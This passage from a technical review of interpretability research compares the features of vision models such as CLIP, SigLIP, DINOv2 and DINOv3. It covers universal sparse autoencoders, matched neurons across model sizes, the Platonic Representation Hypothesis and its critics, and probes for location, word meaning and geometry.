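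### Shared features in a universal SAE

Thasarathan and colleagues trained their universal SAE on the last layer of these three models. On new ImageNet images, every pair of models gave a positive $R^2$, so the features computed from one model predicted the other's activations better than a constant guess. Features computed from a model's own activations reconstructed those activations best. The table compares these same-model reconstructions with those from SAEs trained on each model alone.

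| Model | Variance explained by the universal SAE | By a separate SAE |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 77% | about 80% |
| SigLIP | 61% | about 70% |
| ViT | 59% | about 70% |

Sharing a dictionary therefore lowered DINOv2's figure by about 3 points and the other two models' figures by about 10 each. Without retraining, the universal SAE still explained 69% of DINOv2's variance on pictures of textures and 75% on photos of celebrities, so the shared dictionary also applies beyond ImageNet's subjects.

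More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features had a firing entropy near 1, meaning they fired about equally often in all three models. A second group had an entropy of around 0.6, close to the 0.63 of a feature that fires equally in two models and never in the third. Few features were below 0.2. On the texture images, however, a third group appeared that fired in only one model, so the choice of test images affects how widely a feature seems to be shared.

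The co-fire proportion is the share of a feature's firings in one model that occur where the feature fires in all three models. It was 26.6% for DINOv2, 34.4% for SigLIP and 32.6% for the ViT. For about a hundred features, it was between 50% and 80%.

The measure counts only patches where a feature fires in all three models, so the lower figure for DINOv2 can't show that SigLIP and the ViT share more features with each other, though Thasarathan and colleagues took it as a sign that they do. For any single feature, a lower proportion in one model only means that the feature fires more often in that model. Suppose a feature fires on 300 patches in DINOv2 and on 200 in each of the others, and 100 of these patches are common to all three. The proportions are 33% for DINOv2 and 50% for the other two, even if SigLIP and the ViT have no other patches in common.

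Features that co-fired often also tended to be important, with a correlation of 0.63. Among features with more than 1,000 co-fires, the correlation was 0.89. Importance here means energy, which measures how much a feature contributes to the reconstruction on average:

$$\mathrm{Energy}(k) = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_x[Z_k(x)]\, D_k \big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $Z_k(x)$ is the feature's activation on patch $x$ and $D_k$ is its direction.

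Part of this correlation comes from how the two measures are defined. Suppose two features each have a direction of length 1 and an activation of 1 whenever they fire. One fires on 10% of patches and has an energy of 0.01, while the other fires on 1% and has an energy of 0.0001. The first feature also has ten times as many chances to co-fire. Frequent features would therefore score higher on both measures even if the models agreed on them no more than on rare ones. A stricter test would compare the co-fire proportion with the damage done by removing the feature from each model.

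### How much comes from the joint training?

The positive $R^2$ between models means that they share information. Joint training can't easily explain it, because if SigLIP's activations contained no information about DINOv2's, no encoder could use them to predict DINOv2's activations on new images.

The number of evenly firing features is weaker evidence, because joint training favors shared features. Suppose SigLIP represents "brown" and "grass" separately, while DINOv2 has a single direction for brown grass. SigLIP's encoder can learn to activate a "brown grass" feature when both SigLIP directions are present, because this helps reconstruct DINOv2's vector. The feature then fires in both models, although an SAE trained on SigLIP alone might never have found it. This may be one reason why only 23% to 38% of the joint features had a close counterpart in the separate SAEs.

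The objective did not make every feature universal, as the group at 0.6 shows. But the figure of 1,000 reflects both the three models and the training method. Training the same kind of SAE on one trained and one untrained network would show how many evenly firing features the method produces by itself.

### Matched neurons in larger models

Matching neurons avoids this problem because the neurons exist before anyone compares the models. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) suggested that different models learn some of the same concepts because these concepts are inherent in the visual world. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) examined how the number of matched neurons changes with model size.

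The study used three families of image encoders: OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. Each encoder was paired with an image-generating diffusion model of about the same size. The models ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters and had about 40,000 to 600,000 MLP neurons. For each pair of models, the study generated 50,000 images and counted the pairs of neurons, one from each model, that were each other's most correlated partner, with no minimum correlation required.

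The counts closely followed a power law,

$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of matched neurons, $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models, and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, the number of matches grows more slowly than the models do. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a model with ten times as many neurons has

$$10^{0.6} \approx 4.0$$

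times as many matched neurons, but they make up only

$$\frac{10^{0.6}}{10} = 10^{-0.4} \approx 0.40$$

of the former fraction. If 5,000 of 100,000 neurons had a match in the smaller model, about 20,000 of 1,000,000 would have one in the larger, so the share would fall from 5% to 2%. An exponent of 0.5 would leave 32% of the former fraction, and 0.7 would leave 50%.

A larger model has more neurons that could match, which might by itself raise the number of matches. To test this, Dravid and colleagues repeated the procedure with untrained networks. They found few matches, and the number did not grow consistently with model size. They also shuffled the positions of one trained model's activations, so that each neuron kept its usual range of values but no longer responded to the same inputs as its partner. This left only about 20 to 100 matches. The growth in trained models therefore depends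 on what the neurons have learned to respond to.

Larger models may also have had more training. The researchers separated the two factors in language models by comparing Pythia models of different sizes trained on the same amount of text. The exponent reached about 0.68 early in training and then hardly changed. The researchers did not have a similar series of vision models.

The vision curves have other weaknesses. The DINOv2 curve has only three model sizes, and almost any three rising points lie close to some power law. The researchers also had to switch to different diffusion models for the two largest sizes in the other families, so the generator's design changed along with its size. DINOv3 did not fit the pattern, since its number of matches did not rise steadily. The researchers suspect that Gram anchoring, an added constraint on its patch tokens, changes how it organizes features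 among neurons. The trend is therefore common among the tested families but does not hold for all vision models.

### The capacity explanation

Dravid and colleagues attribute the slow growth to a shortage of neurons. A model has more features to represent than neurons, so only the most useful features can each have a mostly dedicated neuron. Two models are likely to dedicate neurons to the same useful features. They mix the less useful features in different ways, so the mixed neurons have no clear match in the other model.

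In their mathematical version, features are ranked by importance, and the feature of rank $r$ has importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. The score $s_r$ measures how strongly feature $r$ stands out from everything else in its best neuron. A model with $N$ neurons distributes these scores to achieve

$$\max_{s_r\ge 0}\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

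where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a mixed feature somewhat cleaner helps more than perfecting one that is already clean. The solution is

$$s_r = \max\Big(\Big(\frac{r_0}{r}\Big)^{\beta}-1,\;0\Big).$$

Features beyond rank $r_0$ do not have their own neurons. To stay within the budget, $r_0$ has to grow roughly as $N^{1/\beta}$, and the number of features clean enough to match grows at the same rate. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to $\beta \approx 1.67$.

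The table shows an example with $\beta = 2$, in which a feature needs a score of at least 3 to be matched. If a feature scores 3 in both models, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.75 between its two neurons.

| Rank of feature | Score in a small model ($r_0 = 10$) | Score with ten times as many neurons ($r_0 \approx 29.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 867 |
| 5 | 3 | 34 |
| 14 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.2 |
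| 30 | 0 | 0 |

The small model has 5 matchable features, and the large one, with ten times as many neurons, has 14. The features that were matchable in the small model are also much cleaner in the large one.

The researchers did not measure $\beta$ separately, so any exponent between 0 and 1 would fit the theory. Its prediction about cleanliness is a better test. They showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models, the share of matched neurons that passed rose with model size, while the share of unmatched neurons that passed fell. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 used such images to predict which new ones would activate a neuron, and was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The trend is more reliable than any single judgment, which depends on how broadly a feature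 is defined. For example, a neuron that responds to cats and dogs represents one feature if they are classed as mammals, but two if they are classed by species.

Matched neurons also seem to matter more for a model's predictions, although the evidence comes from language models. In Pythia-160M, 2,672 of 36,864 neurons had a match in GPT-2. Zeroing them hurt the model's predictions far more than zeroing the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers.

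### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Other researchers have found that models become more alike as they improve, which seems to conflict with the falling share of matched neurons. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when trained on different data with different objectives. They named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

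They compare models by the similarity that each assigns to pairs of inputs. If $f(x_i)$ is a model's vector for image $x_i$, this similarity is

$$K(x_i,x_j)=\langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle.$$

Two models are aligned if they produce similar tables of these values, even if their vectors have different lengths and coordinates. To measure this in practice, Huh and colleagues found each image's $k$ nearest neighbors in both models and calculated the fraction that were the same. If four of a dog photo's ten nearest neighbors in CLIP are also among its ten nearest in DINOv2, its score is 0.4.

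They applied this to 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data. Models that did well on more tasks were more aligned with one another than weaker models were. One explanation they offer is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Another is that a larger model is more likely to be able to express the best representation. They also gave images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and found that better language models were more aligned with the vision models.

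### What the critics dispute

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size can inflate some similarity scores. Measures of overall geometry, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), give unrelated vectors a positive score that grows with the number of dimensions. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score across pairs is higher by chance.

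To correct for both effects, the researchers repeatedly shuffled which image goes with which caption and recalculated the best score. If $\tau$ is the threshold that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time, the corrected score is

$$\max\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\Big).$$

With a threshold of 0.4, the correction lowers a score of 0.5 to 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. When similarity was measured by nearest neighbors instead of CKA, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on how the inputs are arranged overall.

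Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement on neighbors is coarse. The original test used only 1,024 pairs of images and captions, so a car photo's nearest neighbor may be the only other car. With 15 million pairs, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. The overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with the larger set.

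This criticism hardly affects comparisons between vision models. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set in the same way for models that receive the same kind of input, including DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. In another test, they ranked pairs of ImageNet photos by similarity, and the rankings from DINOv2 and DINOv3 had a correlation of about 0.82. Vision models therefore agree on much finer distinctions than a vision model and a language model do, though these tests don't show whether larger vision models agree more.

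High similarity also doesn't always come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. In contrast, trained networks had more matched neurons than untrained ones, which had very few. A match between neurons is therefore better evidence of shared learning than an uncorrected CKA score.

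Two papers also question the claim that models converge on reality itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measured alignment may partly reflect chance correlations, and that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to address how models use their representations in tasks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what models are converging to. It adds that model capacity is unlikely to fully explain alignment, because representations also depend on the data used to compare them.

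### Similar spaces with different neurons

Overall similarity can rise while the share of matched neurons falls because the two measures treat coordinates differently. Suppose the rows of a matrix $F$ are one model's vectors for a set of images, and a second model has the same vectors after a rotation $Q$. Its similarities are

$$(FQ)(FQ)^{\top} = F\,QQ^{\top}F^{\top} = FF^{\top},$$

so the two models agree perfectly on how similar all the images are. Their individual coordinates can still differ. If one model has separate neurons for fur, $a$, and water, $b$, the other might have the neurons $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. If $a$ and $b$ vary independently and equally, each neuron in the second model has a correlation of only 0.71 in size with either neuron in the first. When a rotation spreads a feature evenly over 100 neurons, the correlation with each is only 0.1.

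Some evidence suggests that real models differ in roughly this way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigns each word the direction inside a model that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. After a single rotation, these directions mostly agree between vision and language models. Adding a word's rotated direction from a text-only model to some of the patch tokens in a vision-language model changed which object the vision-language model reported there. Two models can therefore use corresponding directions even if their neurons don't match.

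The measures also weight features differently. The share of matched neurons counts every neuron equally, while overall similarity depends mostly on the directions along which the vectors vary most. In a made-up example, two small models have 1,000 neurons each, and the 100 that match account for 60% of the variation between images. Two larger models have 10,000 neurons each, and the 400 that match account for 80%. The matched share falls from 10% to 4%, but the larger models can still be more alike overall because their matched neurons account for more of the variation.

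The findings of Huh and colleagues and of Dravid and colleagues are therefore compatible, but they come from different sets of models. Dravid and colleagues also matched every encoder with an image generator, while Huh and colleagues averaged over many pairs of vision models. A direct test would measure both kinds of similarity in the same pairs of encoders at several sizes. If the explanation is right, then as the encoders get larger, a rotation fitted on some images should align each pair better on new images, while the share of matched neurons falls.

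## What do image-text and image-only models represent differently?

Two vision models can agree on which images are similar and still differ in individual features. The best-known differences concern meaning and geometry. CLIP and SigLIP have features that connect things that look different but mean the same, such as an object and its written name. Training on captions may not fully explain these features, because the largest DINOv3 models, which learned without captions, also connect written words with pictures. DINOv2 has features for perspective and depth that did not appear in two models compared with it.

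### Pictures and written names

Goh and colleagues made the first observation of this kind in 2021, when they reported "multimodal neurons" in CLIP. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason et al., 2026) describes them as neurons that respond to the same concept in pictures and in writing. For example, a spider neuron would respond to both a photo of a spider and a photo of the word "spider". The two images share almost no shapes or colors, but their captions probably both contain the word, so CLIP's training pulls their vectors towards those of similar text.

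Thasarathan and colleagues found a similar feature in SigLIP. They searched their universal SAE, a dictionary shared by SigLIP, DINOv2 and a label-trained ViT, for features that fire almost only in one model. One SigLIP feature fires on star shapes and also on a bottle cap and a sign that show the word "star" or some of its letters. A second fires on musical instruments and printed notes, and a third on the letter C. The images they generated to activate these features as strongly as possible contained both objects and printed text.

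Only the star feature clearly links a thing to its written name, because musical notes are not a word and the letter C is only writing. The examples show that SigLIP has at least one such feature, but not how common such features are.

### Countries and accidents in CLIP

The country-specific features that Stevens and colleagues found in CLIP respond to very different symbols of the same country.

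| CLIP feature | Active on | Not active on |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag, the sidewalk pattern at Copacabana Beach | Machu Picchu, the Argentinian flag |
| Germany | the Brandenburg Gate, national team uniforms, Oktoberfest | the Belgian flag |
| United States | national symbols, a portrait of George Washington | a portrait of Louis XIV of France |

The images in the last column are useful controls. The Belgian flag has the same three colors as the German one, so a feature for those colors would have responded to both.

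Another CLIP feature is active on photos of car accidents and crashed planes, and on a cartoon of a crash. It also responds to damaged metal in general, so it may partly represent a visual property. The cartoon is better evidence than the photos that the feature represents accidents, because a drawing doesn't have the texture of crumpled metal.

Stevens and colleagues then looked for counterparts in DINOv2 by running the same pictures through its SAE and examining the features that activated. The closest match for "Brazil" was active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. The closest match for "accident" was not reliably active on all the examples, and its strongest ImageNet images were unrelated to crashes. DINOv2 did have features for particular signs of an accident, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but they found none that covered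 both photographs and cartoons.

They suggested that captions explain the difference. A news photo and a cartoon of a crash may have similar captions, which can lead CLIP to group them. DINOv2's training compares only images, so it provides no such link between styles.

### What the search could have missed

Stevens and colleagues searched for a few selected concepts and did not count how many CLIP features lack a counterpart in DINOv2. They also started from CLIP's features, so they could not find anything that DINOv2 represents and CLIP doesn't.

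The search looked for the most active features, so a weak feature for Brazil in DINOv2 could have ranked below stronger ones for buildings, sky or the color green. A second SAE for DINOv2 might also have found different features. Both SAEs learned only from patch tokens of ImageNet pictures. The country where a photo was taken is a property of the whole image, so it may be easier to find in the class token.

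Some evidence also suggests that DINOv2 can generalize across styles. Oquab and colleagues reported that it captures object parts and scene geometry regardless of the type of image. This makes it less plausible that DINOv2's features are generally tied to one style, though it doesn't show that the model has a concept of accidents.

A linear probe would be a better test than a search through one dictionary. It is a simple model that tries to read a property directly from the frozen activations. For Brazil, it would compute

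$$\text{score}(x) = w^{\top}x + b$$

for each activation vector $x$, with $w$ and $b$ chosen so that Brazilian pictures score high and others score low. If this worked for DINOv2, the information would be present even if the SAE had no single feature for it. If it worked for CLIP but failed for DINOv2, DINOv2 would probably lack the information, at least in a form that a linear model can read.

A probe might succeed just by adding up separate cues, such as the flag and the Copacabana sidewalk. To find out whether DINOv2 has a single feature like CLIP's, researchers could train the probe on flags and city views, then test it on pictures of sports and festivals. For accidents, they could train it on photographs and test it on cartoons. Stevens and colleagues did not run such tests.

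### Probing for location

Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, ran a related probe. They tried to predict the latitude and longitude of a photo from a model's class token, using ridge regression:

$$\min_{W}\; \lVert Y - AW\rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert_F^2.$$

Here $A$ contains the activations for all photos, $Y$ their coordinates and $W$ the probe's weights. The second term keeps the weights small. The researchers report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. They used photos of landmarks and 40 groups of Flickr photos, such as streets, food and signs, and limited the number of photos from any one region.

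CLIP's Base-size model did better on average than the largest DINOv2 model, which has about a billion parameters. Because these models were trained on different images, Locatelli and colleagues also compared models that were all trained on the MetaCLIP dataset. The table shows the results for landmarks.

| Model | Parameters | Images processed in training, with repeats | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
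| MetaCLIP | 87 million | 12.8 billion | 0.53 |
| MetaCLIP | 300 million | 12.8 billion | 0.70 |
| MetaCLIP | 600 million | 12.8 billion | 0.73 |
| Web-DINO | 300 million | 2 billion | 0.26 |
| Web-DINO | 1 billion | 2 billion | 0.39 |
| Web-DINO | 7 billion | 8 billion | 0.56 |
| Masked autoencoder | 300 million | 2 billion | 0.11 |
| Masked autoencoder | 1 billion | 2 billion | 0.14 |

At 300 million parameters, MetaCLIP scores much higher on location than Web-DINO, but it also processed more than six times as many images. The largest Web-DINO still scores lower than this MetaCLIP, even though it has 23 times as many parameters and MetaCLIP processed only 1.6 times as many images. Captions therefore seem to help considerably, but models can learn about location without them, since Web-DINO's score more than doubled between its smallest and largest versions.

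This was already apparent before DINOv2. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) reports that SEER, a family of models trained on random internet images without captions, achieved the best geolocation results of its time, and that larger SEER models did better.

Locatelli and colleagues tested two other explanations for the low scores of image-only models. They used a small neural network to check whether these models store locations in a form that a linear probe can't read, but it did not do much better. They also checked whether the information is in the patch tokens instead of the class token by using the highest and lowest values across all tokens, and the image-only models' scores fell. Those values summarize the patches crudely, but the drop suggests that an SAE trained only on patch tokens is not the best place to look for countries in DINOv2.

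Part of the advantage of image-text models may come from their ability to read text in images. They could infer location from photos of signs and text, but the image-only models could not. A model that can recognize Portuguese on a street sign doesn't need a general concept of Brazil to place the photo.

Memorization could also explain the results, because the Flickr photos were public before any of the models existed. Locatelli and colleagues removed photos whose captions referred to coordinates or countries, and the results hardly changed. Memorized captions are therefore less likely to be the main explanation, although some remaining captions may have named a city or landmark.

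The researchers also fine-tuned several models to name the country shown in a landmark photo. CLIP's Large model reached 36% accuracy, compared with 29% for DINOv2's Large model and 32% for its largest. An ordinary ViT reached 23% and a masked autoencoder 15%. These results are less direct evidence about the models' original features, because fine-tuning changed the models. Still, the small gap between CLIP and DINOv2 does not fit the idea that only one of them represents countries.

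The results are similar for other kinds of knowledge. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) used linear probes to test whether models represent the attributes that people associate with objects. Image-text models did best, but an image-only Swin model and, to a lesser extent, DINOv2 also did well, with results comparable to those of modern language models. MaxViT, trained on ImageNet labels, did worse than the image-only Swin, so training on labels does not always help a model learn these attributes.

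### Word meaning in DINOv3

Gjølbye and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against a simple division between the two groups. They tested whether models group written words by meaning, using 1,481 words and names and 80 invented words:

1. Write each word on 96 background photos in various fonts, sizes and positions.
2. Make a control image for each one, with a scrambled texture in place of the letters.
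3. Subtract the model's vector for the control from its vector for the word image, and average the differences over the backgrounds.
4. Subtract the average over all words. The result is the word's direction.

If $f$ is the model, $x_s \oplus w$ is background $s$ with word $w$, and $x_s \oplus \tilde w_s$ is its control, step 3 computes

$$\hat\tau_w = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\big[f(x_s\oplus w) - f(x_s\oplus \tilde w_s)\big].$$

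The researchers then checked whether the ten nearest neighbors of a country's direction included its capital, and ran the same check for synonyms. In a separate test, they compared the directions for 200 ImageNet class names, such as "tiger", with the average image vector for each of the 1,000 classes. The last column shows how often the right class was among the ten closest.

| Model | Captions in training | Capitals | Synonyms | Pictures of the named class |
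|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Base | yes | 55.0% | 20.0% | 85.5% |
| SigLIP 2, Base | yes | 18.3% | 6.0% | 63.0% |
| DINOv3-H | no | 60.0% | 6.0% | 64.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | no | 60.0% | 10.0% | 32.5% |
| DINOv3, Large | no | 11.7% | 1.3% | 12.0% |
| DINOv2, largest | no | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Web-DINO, 1 billion parameters | no | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Untrained ViT | no | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

On capitals, the two largest DINOv3 models did better than SigLIP 2 and about as well as CLIP. The five-point lead over CLIP could easily be chance, because the test had only 60 pairs of countries and capitals. DINOv2 did no better than an untrained network, which fits the earlier finding that CLIP and SigLIP connect words with meanings and DINOv2 doesn't. But that finding does not extend to all image-only models.

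Similar spelling doesn't explain the results. The researchers chose related words that shared about as many letters as random pairs did, and "germany" and "berlin" are spelled very differently. DINOv3-H's link between words and pictures also doesn't depend on writing in the test pictures. When the researchers excluded pictures with detected text, the average similarity between a word and its class fell only from 0.234 to 0.230.

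These directions are averages over many images and may involve many neurons or features. So although DINOv3-H links the word "tiger" to pictures of tigers, it may not have a single multimodal neuron that responds to both. The two strongest DINOv3 models are not independent, because DINOv3-H was trained to imitate the 7B model.

Gjølbye and colleagues do not know where the models' knowledge of words comes from. It may come from writing in DINOv3's Instagram images. A picture of a tiger with "tiger" printed on it is close to having a caption, even if the model never receives the text separately. Images with several words could also show the model which words are related. Size alone is not enough to produce this knowledge, since the largest DINOv2 model and the Web-DINO model both have at least a billion parameters and don't show it.

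A model can represent how words are related and still be poor at reading. *RADIO1D* (2026) describes DINOv3 as weak at recognizing text in images. Gjølbye and colleagues found only about 2% of synonyms with DINOv3-H when they derived each word's direction from four images instead of 96. The model's information about how words are related may therefore be too weak to help much with a single picture of a page. Further training with captions raised this figure to about 11%, even though the researchers excluded all images with detected text. The experiment can't show whether the captions added new information or made existing information easier to use.

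### Perspective and depth in DINOv2

Thasarathan and colleagues found the opposite kind of difference with the same universal SAE. Several features fired only in DINOv2, and most of them concerned the geometry of a scene:

- lines that converge towards a vanishing point
- scenes viewed at an angle from the left or right
- groups of objects at different depths, and surfaces that slope uphill
- corners and top faces of box-shaped objects, and the rims of domes

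Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 learns these features because it trains on different crops and hidden patches, and both tasks encourage it to represent how surfaces continue and how a scene changes with the viewpoint.

DINOv2 was the only image-only model in the comparison, so its features may not be typical of such models. SigLIP and the ViT might represent perspective through several other features in the dictionary. The researchers used only each model's last layer, and SigLIP may represent geometry more clearly in an earlier one. A linear probe for surface angle or depth, applied to several layers of all three models, would help test these possibilities.

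### A survey of DINOv2's features

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied DINOv2 in more detail. They trained an archetypal SAE on its tokens, with 32,000 features, of which an average of eight are active per token. They asked which features matter for classifying images, segmenting them (assigning each region to a category) and estimating depth.

For each task, they used a linear model that reads DINOv2's activations. If feature $k$ has activation $Z_k$ and direction $D_k$, and the model uses the weights $w_o$ for output $o$, the feature's importance is

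$$\mathbb{E}[Z_k]\,\langle D_k, w_o\rangle.$$

A feature with an average activation of 0.2 and a dot product of 3 has an importance of 0.6, while a more active feature with an average activation of 0.5 and a dot product of 0.4 has an importance of only 0.2.

Segmentation relied on features that are active along object edges. Depth estimation relied on three other groups of features, which respond to perspective lines, to shadows and soft changes in light, and to changes in texture such as blur. People also use these cues to judge depth with one eye. DINOv2 learned them without any depth measurements, which supports the finding that it has features for geometry. But Fel and colleagues studied only DINOv2, so their survey does not show that CLIP lacks these features.

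For each ImageNet class, one feature important for classification was typically active on the object. Another, less expected, was active everywhere except on the object, but only if the object was in the picture. Someone who looked only at where this second feature is active might label it "grass" when it depends on a rabbit being in the picture. Labels based on highlighted patches can therefore be wrong, including those in the search for DINOv2 counterparts to CLIP's features.

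Fel and colleagues also found hundreds of features that are active only on DINOv2's register tokens, which don't correspond to any image patch. These features represent properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur, artistic style and wide-angle lens distortion. Only one feature was specific to the class token. An SAE trained only on patch tokens can miss such features, so DINOv2 may represent more about whole scenes than patch features suggest.

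### Position and detail in newer models

Image-only models also tend to keep information closer to the part of the image it describes. Kravets and colleagues tested whether an object's feature was most active on the object itself. With Gemma-2-2B, DINOv2 scored 93%, I-JEPA 70% and CLIP 20%. CLIP scored higher with larger language models, but still lower than both image-only models.

I-JEPA's result suggests that this difference is not unique to DINO models. Kravets and colleagues attribute it to the training objectives. CLIP is trained to match a whole image with its caption, which does little to encourage keeping each object's information in the right patch. DINOv2 and I-JEPA are trained to predict hidden regions, for which position matters.

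*RADIO1D* compared DINOv3 with SigLIP 2. It reduced each patch's vector to three numbers and displayed them as a color. DINOv3's colors smoothly followed the structure of fur and leaves, while SigLIP 2's were noisier and more fragmented. Three of SigLIP 2's tokens stood out because they summarized the whole image. The DINO-like tasks at the end of SigLIP 2's training therefore did not fully give it DINO-like patch features, though training on them for longer might have had more effect.

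### Evidence from multimodal language models

If image-text and image-only models represent different things, a language model should benefit from having both. Stevens and colleagues note that Cambrian-1, a multimodal language model, improved when it used CLIP and DINOv2 together. They suggest that CLIP contributes abstract concepts and DINOv2 contributes visual detail. The improvement is consistent with this, but it could also come from the extra visual input that a second encoder provides. Comparing this pair with two different CLIP models would show how much of the gain comes from combining different training methods.

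Liu and colleagues tested CLIP and DINO separately, connecting each of their matched models to two language models, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2-7B.

| Questions | CLIP with Vicuna | DINO with Vicuna | CLIP with Qwen2 | DINO with Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.2% | 46.2% | 57.9% | 54.0% |
| Reasoning | 41.2% | 41.5% | 47.7% | 47.6% |
| Documents and charts | 33.2% | 33.1% | 40.6% | 39.9% |
| Reading text | 47.5% | 40.0% | 51.4% | 47.6% |

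CLIP was better at reading text with both language models, but its lead was 3.8 points with Qwen2, compared with 7.5 with the other model. On general questions, it led only with Qwen2. A language model can apparently make up for some of an image model's weaknesses and fail to use some of its strengths, so a difference in answers isn't a direct measure of a difference in features.

### Are captions the cause?

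The matched CLIP and DINO models that Liu and colleagues trained provide the most direct test of the effect of captions. The researchers showed both models pictures of single letters and digits. The average similarity between different symbols was 0.71 in CLIP and 0.88 in DINO, so CLIP separated them more clearly. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, the averages were 0.50 in CLIP and 0.48 in DINO. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that DINO is more sensitive to patterns, but the difference is too small to support much of a conclusion. The result for letters and digits is better evidence that captions help a model distinguish written symbols.

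*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) argues that visual representations do not need language supervision, citing the question-answering scores of large image-only models. The DINOv3 results support this for some word meanings. But models with equal question-answering scores can have different features, and the location probes found a clear advantage for models trained with captions.

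The evidence fits a weaker version of the claim by Stevens and colleagues. Captions make it easier to learn features that connect images by meaning, and smaller models can learn these features with captions when image-only models of the same size do not. Large image-only models can also learn some of the same connections, possibly with the help of writing in the pictures. No one has yet tested whether they learn a single "Brazil" or "accident" feature.

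| Claimed difference | Models | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features link things to their written names | CLIP and SigLIP, not DINOv2 | Neurons in CLIP, one clear SigLIP feature, and word tests by Gjølbye and colleagues | Good for DINOv2, but large DINOv3 models also link words and pictures |
| Features for individual countries | CLIP, not DINOv2 | Manual search by Stevens and colleagues, location probes by Locatelli and colleagues | Good that image-text models represent location better, weak that DINOv2 has no country features |
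| One feature for accidents across styles | CLIP, not DINOv2 | One feature and a manual search by Stevens and colleagues | Weak |
| Features for perspective and depth | DINOv2, not SigLIP or a label-trained ViT | Universal SAE by Thasarathan and colleagues, survey by Fel and colleagues | Good that DINOv2 has them, weak that the others lack them |
| Information stays close to the right patch | DINOv2 and I-JEPA more than CLIP, DINOv3 more than SigLIP 2 | Object test by Kravets and colleagues, color maps in *RADIO1D* | Moderate, since the size of the difference depends on the language model |
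| Better reading of text in images | CLIP more than DINO | Matched training by Liu and colleagues | Good for small models, but text-rich training images can close the gap |
| Captions cause abstract features | image-text more than image-only models | Matched training and location probes | Moderate that captions help, weak that they are necessary |
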